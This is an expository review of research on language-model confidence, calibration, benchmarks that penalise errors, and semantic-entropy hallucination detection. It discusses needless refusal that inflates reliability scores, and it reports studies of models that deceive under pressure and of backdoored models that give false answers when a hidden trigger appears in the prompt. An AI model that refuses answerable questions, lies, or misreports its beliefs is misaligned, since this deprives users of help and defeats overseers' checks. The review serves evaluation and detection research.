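When a model states its confidence as a number, researchers don't have to judge how confident its wording sounds. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 30 open models answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. On eight tasks with fixed answer options, the researchers compared each rating with the probability the model assigned to the option it chose.

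For individual answers, the correlation between stated and internal confidence averaged 0.135, which means that one accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. When both are averaged over each task, the correlation is 0.48. But most decisions that depend on confidence, such as whether to abstain, concern single answers.

Part of the reason is that the ratings bunch together. Smaller base models (trained only to continue text) mostly gave an 8 or a 10, so their ratings did little to distinguish one answer from another. In larger models trained to follow instructions, the internal probabilities also bunched together near 1. Zhang and colleagues call stated confidence a "lossy channel" because many different internal states produce the same rating. Ratings that were more spread out correlated better with internal confidence, but their values were further from it.

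Stated and internal confidence were slightly more correlated in instruction-trained models than in base models (0.172 against 0.118), though the difference could be chance. The instruction-trained models' stated confidence was worse calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.287 against 0.191. Adding criticism, praise or irrelevant text to the prompt raised stated confidence in every case and weakened its link to the internal probabilities. Telling models to report their final-layer probabilities made no significant difference.

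A low correlation between stated and internal confidence does not show which is the better guide to whether an answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues stress that token probabilities are often miscalibrated, and on one of the GPT-3 test sets stated confidence was much more accurate than token probabilities. A model could therefore look unfaithful because its stated confidence reflects information that the chosen internal estimate misses. The disagreement among the three estimates in reasoning models is a harder problem for the idea of faithfulness, because a model may not have a single internal confidence for its stated confidence to match.

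### Attempts to close the gap

Miao and Ungar argue in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) that models have good internal confidence estimates but fail to put them into words. They studied three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one probe to predict from a model's activations how often the model would answer a question correctly, and another to predict the confidence it would state. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. Each probe corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the two directions were almost perpendicular, which suggests that the stated confidence makes little use of the information that predicts accuracy.

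They then used activation steering to change the models' stated confidence. For each question, the first probe predicted the chance of success, and they steered the model by the amount that would, on average, make it state that figure. On a set of mathematics problems, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

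This is a large improvement in calibration but weak evidence about faithfulness. The researchers trained the first probe on answers marked correct or incorrect, so steering moves the model's stated confidence towards its predicted accuracy. A program could get the same benefit by showing users the probe's prediction. The probe may also have learned mostly which questions are difficult, which was already a concern with P(IK).

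Miao and Ungar also report that the directions for accuracy and stated confidence became opposed when they asked a model, in one prompt, both to rate its confidence and to solve the problem. They call this "reasoning contamination" and recommend separate prompts. But they asked for the rating first and took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the effect seems to come from the combined request.

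*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found a similar contrast in forecasting. Predictions with a stated confidence of 0.93 were right only 70% of the time. A probe on the model's activations had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. The two were almost equally good at ranking predictions, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. So the probe's advantage was in calibration, and adjusting the stated confidences using past results might have achieved much the same.

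Developers can also train models to give calibrated reports in the first place, usually with reinforcement learning.

### The same answer under a different prompt

Stated confidence also depends on how the model is asked for it. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions. After each model answered, the researchers asked it for the probability that its answer was correct. They then asked about the same answer twice more, first with a reworded prompt and then for the probability that it was wrong.

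Changing only the wording moved the stated probability by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across a cut-off of 0.8. A company that automatically releases answers above 0.8 and sends the rest to a reviewer would handle those answers differently, even though the answers themselves were the same.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found stated confidence fairly stable when the prompt changed. Its robustness score averaged 0.986 when the researchers reworded the request for an answer and 0.913 when they reworded the request for confidence. Even a small average shift can move answers across a confidence cut-off if they are already close to it. Stated confidence can also depend on who the answer is attributed to. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites earlier work in which a chat model was more confident in its own answer than in the same answer attributed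 to the user.

Repeated sampling avoids the problem of wording but can miss errors that a model makes consistently. Meyer and colleagues drew three more answers to each question and measured how many agreed with the first. All three new answers repeated the mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. One of the repeated errors was a false claim about the origin of the ambulance. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet, compared with 0.956 and 0.937 for the confidence the models stated with their original answers.

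These figures are rough because there were so few errors. The study also checked the answer key, which is useful at any sample size because a confident correct answer looks like overconfidence if the key is wrong. It found that automatic marking had counted four correct DeepSeek answers and three correct Sonnet answers as wrong, in one case because the key gave the wrong number of Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors.

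### Can confidence reveal deception?

A lie differs from a mistake in that the speaker believes the statement is false. A model's low internal confidence in its own statement doesn't establish deception, because honest guesses also have low confidence. A model can also deceive without being uncertain about anything. It may assign near certainty to Canberra being Australia's capital and still write "Sydney" because of an instruction or an incentive. Ten sampled answers could then all be "Sydney", and the token "Sydney" could have a probability close to 1. Agreement between samples and token probabilities measure how strongly the model favors an output, whether or not it represents that output as true.

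A more promising approach is to ask the model separately how likely its answer is to be true. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) tested this by having three open models report two numbers with each answer. Belief was how likely the answer was to be factually correct, and commitment was how firmly the model could defend it if challenged. A separate model, GPT-5-Nano, flagged deceptive responses based on the question, reasoning and answer, and its flags agreed well with those of human raters.

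When the prompt asked for a plain or a credible falsehood, average belief in the deceptive answers was only 0.05 to 0.12, while average commitment was 0.21 to 0.52. Also asking for maximum certainty raised commitment but hardly changed belief. For Qwen3-32B on one set of ethical dilemmas, for example, commitment rose from 0.44 to 0.85 while belief went from 0.07 to 0.05. When people compared two deceptive responses to the same prompt, they said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment 78% of the time.

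A model that has just been told to give a false answer can be expected to report low belief in it. The harder test used scenarios that pressured the model to mislead without instructing it to. The table shows the AUROC for distinguishing flagged responses from the rest in these scenarios.

| Model and test set | Low belief | Low commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, DeceptionBench | 0.884 | 0.732 |
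| Qwen3-32B, MASK | 0.864 | 0.723 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, DeceptionBench | 0.716 | not given here |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, MASK | 0.825 | not given here |

Average token probability did worse than reported belief for both models. Asad and colleagues also give a figure of up to 0.99, but it pools instructed and uninstructed deception, so it partly reflects differences between the prompts.

The original prompt does not fully explain the low belief. The researchers showed Qwen and GLM their uninstructed answers in a fresh conversation containing only the question and the answer. Average belief was 0.16 to 0.56 for flagged answers and 0.77 to 0.81 for the others.

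Two features of the design make the results harder to interpret. Many of the scenarios ask for advice or advertising copy, which can't be factually correct in the way a trivia answer can. In one example, Qwen suggests describing a counterfeit by its resemblance to luxury goods without naming a brand, and reports a belief of 0.05. Qwen may have reported a low number more because it recognized that the suggestion is wrong to follow than because it judged some claim false. The flags and the belief reports also overlap. In another example, the reasoning that GPT-5-Nano read already contains the belief category the model went on to report.

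The method failed on some models with a backdoor, which is behaviour that training has tied to a hidden trigger. These models answered yes-or-no questions correctly unless the user's message contained an irrelevant detail, such as a female name, in which case they gave the opposite answer. When triggered, a Gemma model reported an average belief of 0.84 in its false answers, and a Qwen model 0.87. For the Qwen model, belief, commitment and token probability all separated true answers from false ones no better than chance. The belief score can't show whether such a model has learned to treat the false answer as true, and so is mistaken rather than lying, or has learned to misreport its belief to match the answer. Asad and colleagues did not test models trained to manipulate their belief reports, the case where an overseer would most need a working detector.

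## Evaluations that penalise wrong answers and allow "I don't know"

Whether a model declines to answer when it is unsure depends partly on how developers score it, because they use test results to decide how to train a model and which version to release. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual scoring methods train models to guess. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

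### Errors left over from pretraining

Kalai and colleagues first show that pretraining, in which a model learns to continue text, would produce some false statements even if all the training text were true. They compare writing statements with sorting them into valid and invalid ones, which is in some ways easier. Any language model can be used for sorting by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. They prove that a model's rate of false output is at least twice its rate of sorting mistakes on an even mix of valid and invalid statements, minus two terms. One is the ratio of valid to invalid responses, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. The other measures the model's miscalibration at the cut-off, which pretraining tends to keep small.

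Correct birthdays are hard to tell from incorrect ones because birthdays follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear once is a standard estimate of how much remains unseen. A calibrated model that has never seen someone's birthday spreads its probability over many dates, and the program running it then draws one.

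This doesn't make hallucinations inevitable in a finished product. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions they cover and say "I don't know" to everything else. Further training could move a language model in that direction, so the second half of the argument is about why it hasn't done so reliably.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess therefore never scores below an abstention, and scores higher on average if it has any chance of being right. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 four-option questions and would have to guess the other 40. It scores 60 points if it abstains on those 40, and an average of 70 if it picks at random.

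Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine use this kind of grading and give no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades replies on a scale from 1 to 10, but even there "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply containing false claims. Giving a model access to web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search fails to find the answer.

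The last premise, that developers tune their models to these tests, is plausible because accuracy dominates the public rankings, but it has the least direct evidence of all the premises. Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under two scoring rules and compare how often it guessed. They argue from the incentive to guess and how common that incentive is. Their argument is consistent with the results of Kumaran and colleagues, whose models abstained selectively once a prompt encouraged them to.

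### The confidence-target rule

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how sure it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty for errors to match. If the confidence target is p, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses p/(1 − p) points. Let q be the model's chance of being right. Its expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q) × p/(1 − p) = (q − p)/(1 − p).

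This is positive when q is above p and negative when q is below it, so a model maximises its expected score by answering exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the target. The rule rearranges the earlier break-even formula, c/(1 + c) for a penalty of c points, to give the penalty for a chosen target.

| Confidence target | Cost of an error | Expected score at q = 0.6 | Expected score at q = 0.8 |
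|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | −1 |

A target of 0 is ordinary right-or-wrong grading. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, which seems to be a misprint, because its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would already pay at a confidence of 0.67.)

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some school and university entrance exams have used them. Kalai and colleagues recommend that test designers state the confidence target in the instructions and add it to established benchmarks, such as the coding test SWE-bench, instead of creating more specialised hallucination tests. They expect a few such tests to have little influence as long as most prominent benchmarks reward guessing.

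The rule does not require the model to report its confidence as a number. Evaluators can give it the same questions with several targets and check whether its errors fall as the target rises. Ideally, the model answers at each target exactly when its chance of being right is high enough, which Kalai and colleagues call "behavioral calibration".

### SimpleQA and its successors

Such scoring is easiest to try on short factual questions, because each has one answer that a grader can check. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions on topics from science to television. Each reply counts as correct, an error or an abstention. The questions are harder than the trivia sets that Kadavath and colleagues used, and at the test's release, GPT-4o and Claude both answered less than half of them correctly. The paper leaves open whether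 a model that does better on short answers also does better on long ones.

*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a set of 1,000 questions, filtered and edited from SimpleQA, that models must answer without tools. It also improves the instructions for the language model that grades the replies. SimpleQA was revised partly because some of its reference answers were wrong. Such mistakes matter more when wrong answers are penalised. Marking a correct answer wrong lowers a model's score by 1 point under right-or-wrong grading, but by 4 points at a target of 0.75, because the model loses 3 points instead of gaining 1.

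*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a related test that uses only facts found in Wikipedia, which a model has probably seen in training. Errors are therefore more likely to come from failed recall than from facts missing from the training text.

### AA-Omniscience

The most detailed recent results come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test that penalises wrong answers, run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Its 6,000 questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised the ambiguous ones. For example, it narrowed a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law by specifying a Privy Council case from 2020.

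Models get no search or other tools. The prompt tells them that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A grading model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply saying that the model isn't certain without checking a source counts as not attempted.

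The main score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. Partial answers and abstentions count as zero. An error loses 1 point, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5. However, the instruction to answer only if "confident" is vaguer than a stated target.

At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page. Artificial Analysis has since replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed the 600 questions it had already published and those that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones. Scores on the two versions are therefore not comparable.

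### Models that change places

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the argument by Kalai and colleagues, illustrates the problem using results from the GPT-5 system card, the company's report on its tests of the GPT-5 models. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got slightly more answers right than gpt-5-thinking-mini but made almost three times as many errors. With any confidence target above about 4%, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher.

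| Test and model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partially correct | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
| AA-Omniscience, GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 19% | 18% | 44 |
| AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Argon | 51% | 7% | 42% | 44 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

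The newer pairs show the same trade-off at much higher accuracy. Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon* gives the accuracy and hallucination rates for Astra and Argon, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) gives the scores behind the last two rows. The shares of wrong answers in these four rows are calculated from those figures, so they are approximate, and the last row adds up to 101% because of rounding. On version 1.1, Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model but comes third on the net score. Carbon comes first despite giving fewer correct answers because it makes far fewer errors.

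The pattern was the same in April 2026, when Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, with 57%, and third for net score, with 20. With that net score, it must have answered about 37% of the questions wrongly and abstained on very few.

Companies also publish their own claims about factual errors, but these can be hard to interpret. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi reports from Google's model card and safety report that hallucinations are down, but complains that he often couldn't tell what a score meant and that Google changed which older model it compared Argon with, so that Argon always won. Google has also claimed that Carbon makes fewer unsupported statements than Argon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Separate figures for correct answers, errors and abstentions are more informative than such claims, because a model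 can reduce its errors either by knowing more or by answering less.

### Models that refuse too much

An obvious objection to penalising errors is that a model can look careful by refusing to answer. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model abstaining on every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth when their benchmark launched. On SimpleQA, such a model would have beaten both of OpenAI's models, since each gave more wrong answers than right ones.

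Hallucination rates are even easier to improve this way. Artificial Analysis defines the rate as the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not correct, so abstentions and partial answers lower it. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate in September 2026, at 1%. When it failed to give the correct answer, it nearly always abstained or gave a partial answer. The rate does not measure how many questions the model answered correctly.

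Despite its name, the "hallucination rate" also doesn't measure how likely a given answer is to be wrong. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26% and GPT-5 had 81%, but Haiku's answers were no more likely to be correct. Haiku answered far fewer questions. It got 16% of them all right and must have got about 22% wrong, while GPT-5 got 39% right and about 49% wrong. Leaving out partial answers, about 42% of Haiku's answers and 44% of GPT-5's were correct.

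The usual reply is that a penalty also discourages needless refusals. A model that declines a question it has a 0.9 probability of answering correctly gives up an expected 0.8 points on AA-Omniscience. Publishing accuracy next to the net score also shows when a model hardly answers anything. Complete abstention has been rare. Of the models evaluated at the benchmark's launch, one attempted 42% of the questions and the rest attempted at least 65%.

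Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, instead of using the net score. This prevents a model from getting full marks by always abstaining, but it can also leave a model like Fable 5.1 with almost no credit for additional correct answers. If Fable turned abstentions on 1% of the questions into correct answers, its accuracy would rise by one percentage point, adding 0.10 points to its index. Its hallucination rate would also rise, from about 69% to 71%, because the same number of errors would be divided by a smaller number of questions not answered correctly. That would subtract about 0.11 points. The two changes would roughly cancel out, whereas the net score always rises with a correct answer.

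### Choosing the penalty

The choice of penalty is somewhat arbitrary, and it can determine which model ranks first. Astra and Argon get almost the same score when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point. The next table applies other penalties to the same replies.

| Confidence target | Cost of an error | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 63 | 51 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 44 | 44 |
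| 0.75 | 3 | 6 | 29 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −107 | −15 |

Astra is clearly ahead when there is no penalty, but Argon is clearly ahead when the penalty is 3 points. At the highest penalty, both score lower than a model that never answers. A penalty of 1 can be too small to discourage guessing much. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on AA-Omniscience in 2025 with a score of 13. Its accuracy was 14 points above Grok 4's 39%, so it got about 53% of the questions right and about 40% wrong. It led because it answered more questions correctly than the other models, even though it rarely answered "I don't know".

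Kalai and colleagues accept that the penalty should ideally reflect the harm a mistake does, which varies between uses. A wrong drug dose, for example, matters more than a wrong film date. But they argue that an arbitrary target is fair as long as the instructions state it. If the target is hidden, each model has to settle on some level of caution, and the ranking depends on which model's level happens to match the penalty. A model can adapt to a stated target, so the same model could come first at every target.

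Astra and Argon were given only a general instruction to be confident and were not told about the penalties used in the table. If they had been given a target of 0.9, they might have abstained more and scored above zero.

Explicit confidence targets solve the problem only if models can follow them, and the models that Kumaran and colleagues tested followed them only roughly. A model may therefore score poorly at a high target because it misjudges its chance of being right, or because it judges that chance well but applies the instruction badly. Developers can train models to follow such targets, and testing at several targets is more informative than testing at one.

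### What an abstention reveals

Even a well-chosen penalty can reward abstentions unrelated to uncertainty. Suppose a program replaced half of o4-mini's SimpleQA answers with "I don't know", choosing them by coin toss. The model would then get about 12% right and 37% wrong, and its net score would improve from −51 to about −25. The coin toss has no information about what the model knows, but it improves the score because o4-mini is wrong more often than right, so removing answers at random removes more errors than correct answers.

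Selective accuracy, the accuracy on the questions a model answers, is a better sign. It would stay at 24% for o4-mini under the coin toss, whereas gpt-5-thinking-mini got 46% of its attempted answers right. Its abstentions probably fell mostly on questions it would have got wrong. The published figures can't prove this, though, because a model that knew more could reach 46% while abstaining at random. Telling these explanations apart requires making the model answer every question first and then checking which ones it skips when allowed to abstain, as Kumaran and colleagues did.

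Even when a model abstains selectively, we can't tell why it declined each question, since it may have done so just because a name was unfamiliar. Judging whether an abstention is honest would require comparing it with the model's internal confidence, and that comparison has the same measurement problems as any test of faithfulness.

Grading by three or four categories also misses honest uncertainty that a model expresses in other ways. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. The vaguer answer may be the most accurate one the model can give, and a user might find it useful, but AA-Omniscience would give it no points even if the grader counted it as partially correct. Kalai and colleagues call the division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", but defend it as a practical improvement on tests that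 grade answers only as right or wrong.

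## Semantic entropy: detecting invented answers by sampling again

Unlike a benchmark question, a user's new question usually comes with no answer key. A detector can still ask the model the question again and check whether the answer changes. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a medical question about the target of the drug Sotorasib. Given identical instructions, a model sometimes names the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

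Farquhar and colleagues call such errors confabulations, meaning answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it depends on irrelevant details, such as the random numbers used to draw tokens. The definition excludes falsehoods learned from mistaken training text, lies told to earn a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning, all of which can produce the same wrong answer every time.

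SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales published in 2023, already used repeated sampling to detect invented answers. It draws extra responses to a prompt and checks the original against them. The idea, as Cherif (2026) explains in *HalluScan*, is that facts a model has learned stay stable across responses while invented ones vary. Its versions compare responses in different ways, for example by word frequencies or by asking questions about the text. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) uses the version it describes as best-performing, in which a separate model estimates the probability that a new response contradicts the original.

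### How it works

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. Ordinary entropy counts "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" as three answers, so a model can look uncertain just because its phrasing varies.

Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers to a question at a temperature of 1. They also draw one answer at a temperature of 0.1, which they treat as the model's best answer and mark right or wrong.

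The ten answers are next grouped by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. Entailment in one direction isn't enough, because "1 October 1998" entails "1998" but not the reverse. The check takes the question into account, since "Paris" is a complete claim only as a reply to a question such as "What is the capital of France?" The researchers used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment after finding that its judgments agreed well with people's. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

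The program then computes the entropy of the groups:

SE(x) = −Σ P(Cᵢ | x) ln P(Cᵢ | x)

Here x is the question, Cᵢ is the i-th group, and the sum runs over all groups. In the standard version, P(Cᵢ | x) is the group's share of the total length-adjusted probability of the sampled answers. The discrete version uses the fraction of samples that fall in the group, so it needs only the text of the answers and works with commercial models that don't return token probabilities.

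Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answers Canberra five times, Sydney three times and Melbourne twice. The discrete semantic entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03 nats, the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms. The table gives the entropy for other splits of the ten answers.

| Sizes of the groups | Semantic entropy (nats) |
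|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.94 |
| 5, 3, 2 | 1.03 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 2.30 |

Ten replies of "Sydney" have an entropy of 0, just like ten replies of "Canberra".

The last step is to flag questions whose entropy is above a chosen cut-off. The score describes the question, so it is the same whichever of the ten answers the user sees. It also isn't a probability of being correct. Ten answers split 7, 1, 1, 1 have higher entropy than ten split 5, 5, even though the most common answer appears seven times instead of five. Converting the entropy into a calibrated probability requires a set of answers marked right or wrong.

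### The 2024 results

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on 400 questions from each of five sets: trivia from TriviaQA, general knowledge from SQuAD, life sciences from BioASQ, real Google searches from NQ-Open, and elementary-school maths problems from SVAMP. Some of the sets come with a passage containing the answer, but the researchers withheld these passages because the models made too few mistakes with them. The models were three sizes of LLaMA 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct and one of Mistral Instruct, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 marked the answers.

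The table shows the average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and question set.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with up to 20 marked examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the wording | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.687 |

The average for semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes, and the discrete version did about as well. The classifier, a simplified form of P(IK), did worse still when its training questions came from a different set than the test questions. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no marked examples. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and the researchers say it might catch up in more capable models.

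The method can fail at the grouping step. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 gave the full date in some samples and only the year in others. The program put these in separate groups and flagged the answer as a confabulation, though the samples did not differ in any important way.

Semantic entropy beat a classifier that could in principle also detect other kinds of error, and Farquhar and colleagues conclude from this that confabulations are a main category of model errors. The result is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the classifier had only 400 training examples per question set and may have been poor at detecting any kind of error.

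Later tests were less favourable. *BEACON* (2026), which combines many signals, reports an AUROC of only 0.595 for semantic entropy alone. Cherif found that on models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the scores rated correct answers as more suspect than wrong ones.

### Checking a biography claim by claim

A paragraph makes many claims, so two versions of it can agree on some points and differ on others. Sampling each sentence again doesn't solve this, because the model may write about a person's family in one sample and their profession in the next. The entropy would then reflect uncertainty about the order of the facts.

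Farquhar and colleagues therefore turned each claim into questions. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, and split the text into 150 claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times, and the researchers computed the discrete semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim. The claim's score was the average over its six questions.

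Suppose a biography says that a footballer was born in Leeds, and the new answers to "Where was he born?" are Leeds, Leeds and York. Including the original answer, the groups have sizes 3 and 1, which gives an entropy of 0.56. Four different birthplaces would give 1.39.

The researchers loosened the grouping rule, putting two answers together if one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. Because GPT-4 often declined to answer, they also assigned the maximum entropy to any question for which more than half the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available".

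Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC on this test than either a version of P(True) adapted to the task or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. P(True) was slightly more accurate than semantic entropy once the program rejected the most suspect 20% of claims. The test had only 45 false claims, so small differences mean little. Most mistakes came from poorly targeted questions, which can miss the detail that is wrong.

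### Reducing the cost

Checking a short answer this way takes ten extra generations as well as the entailment checks. Ten answers with the same meaning need 18 checks, because each of the nine later answers is compared with the first in both directions. Ten answers with different meanings need up to 90. The biographies in the 2024 test had about seven claims each and needed around 130 extra answers apiece, plus the calls that split the text and wrote the questions.

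Fewer samples give a cruder estimate. With two samples, the discrete version can give only two values, 0 if they agree and 0.69 if they don't. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) uses a Bayesian estimator to get more information from each sample. The estimator starts with a range of possible distributions over meanings and gives more weight to those that fit the observed counts. It also uses the probabilities of the sampled answers to rule out some distributions. If one wording of "Canberra" has a probability of 0.95, all other meanings together can have at most 0.05, so a single sample is enough to show that the entropy is low.

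The number of possible meanings is unknown, so the estimator uses a typical range derived from 200 training questions. It then outputs an expected entropy and the uncertainty of that figure. A program can keep sampling until the uncertainty is small enough, which takes fewer samples for easy questions than for hard ones.

Ciosek and colleagues tested Llama 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral Small models on four of the five question sets from the 2024 study. On average, their method needed 41% fewer samples to reach the same AUROC, for example about six instead of ten. The next table shows their results with a fixed number of samples, averaged over the 12 combinations of model and question set.

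| Samples per question | Discrete semantic entropy | Bayesian estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.677 | 0.749 |
| 5 | 0.765 | 0.781 |

The advantage is large at two samples and small at five. On Mistral Small, the largest of the three models, the Bayesian estimator still lost to P(True) on two of the four question sets when it had two samples, but beat it on all four with five samples.

The Bayesian estimator needs the probabilities of the sampled answers, so it doesn't work with GPT-6 Astra or other models that don't return them. Probes that predict semantic entropy from activations avoid repeated sampling but need even more access to the model.

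### Errors that never vary

Semantic entropy can't detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time. DeepSeek and Claude sometimes gave such answers in the small trivia test by Meyer and colleagues. Tan, Sun and colleagues studied these errors on a larger scale in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025). They drew 15 samples per question and called an error self-consistent if every sample meant the same as the model's original wrong answer.

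They then tested detectors on two sets of answers from each model. Both sets contained correct answers and the same number of errors, but one had only self-consistent errors and the other only errors that varied. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two question sets, TriviaQA and SciQ, which has science questions.

| Detector | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
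| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from how Tan and colleagues selected the errors. They chose errors on which the samples agreed, so the entropy of these errors is close to zero. Some correct answers vary a little and therefore have higher entropy than the errors, which is how the AUROC can fall below 0.5. The results for the other detectors are more informative, because the selection did not force them to do worse. An error that the model repeats also tends to have high token probabilities, and the model is more likely to say it is true when asked.

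Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about the same number of self-consistent errors or slightly more. Semantic entropy can therefore detect a smaller share of the errors that larger models make. The counts depend on the sampling temperature, which was 0.5. At the temperature of 1 used in the 2024 study, answers would vary more, so fewer errors would count as self-consistent.

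### One invention leads to another

If a model writes something false partway through a long response, it generates the rest with that falsehood as context and may add more false details that fit it. Researchers call this snowballing.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how often unsupported claims follow one another in long factual answers written by Qwen3 models. Claude, with web search, marked each claim as supported or unsupported. Among responses that contained both kinds, a claim was more likely to be unsupported if the one before it was, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model tested (0.6 billion parameters) and 1.71 in the largest (8 billion).

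He then computed semantic entropy for the first fabrication in a run and for the fabrications that came straight after it.

| Qwen3 model | Entropy of the first fabrication | Entropy of those that followed | Number of first fabrications | Number that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
| 4 billion | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
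| 8 billion | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

The later fabrications had 28% to 34% lower entropy than the first ones, and there were nearly four times as many of them. A detector with a fixed cut-off would therefore tend to miss more of the later ones.

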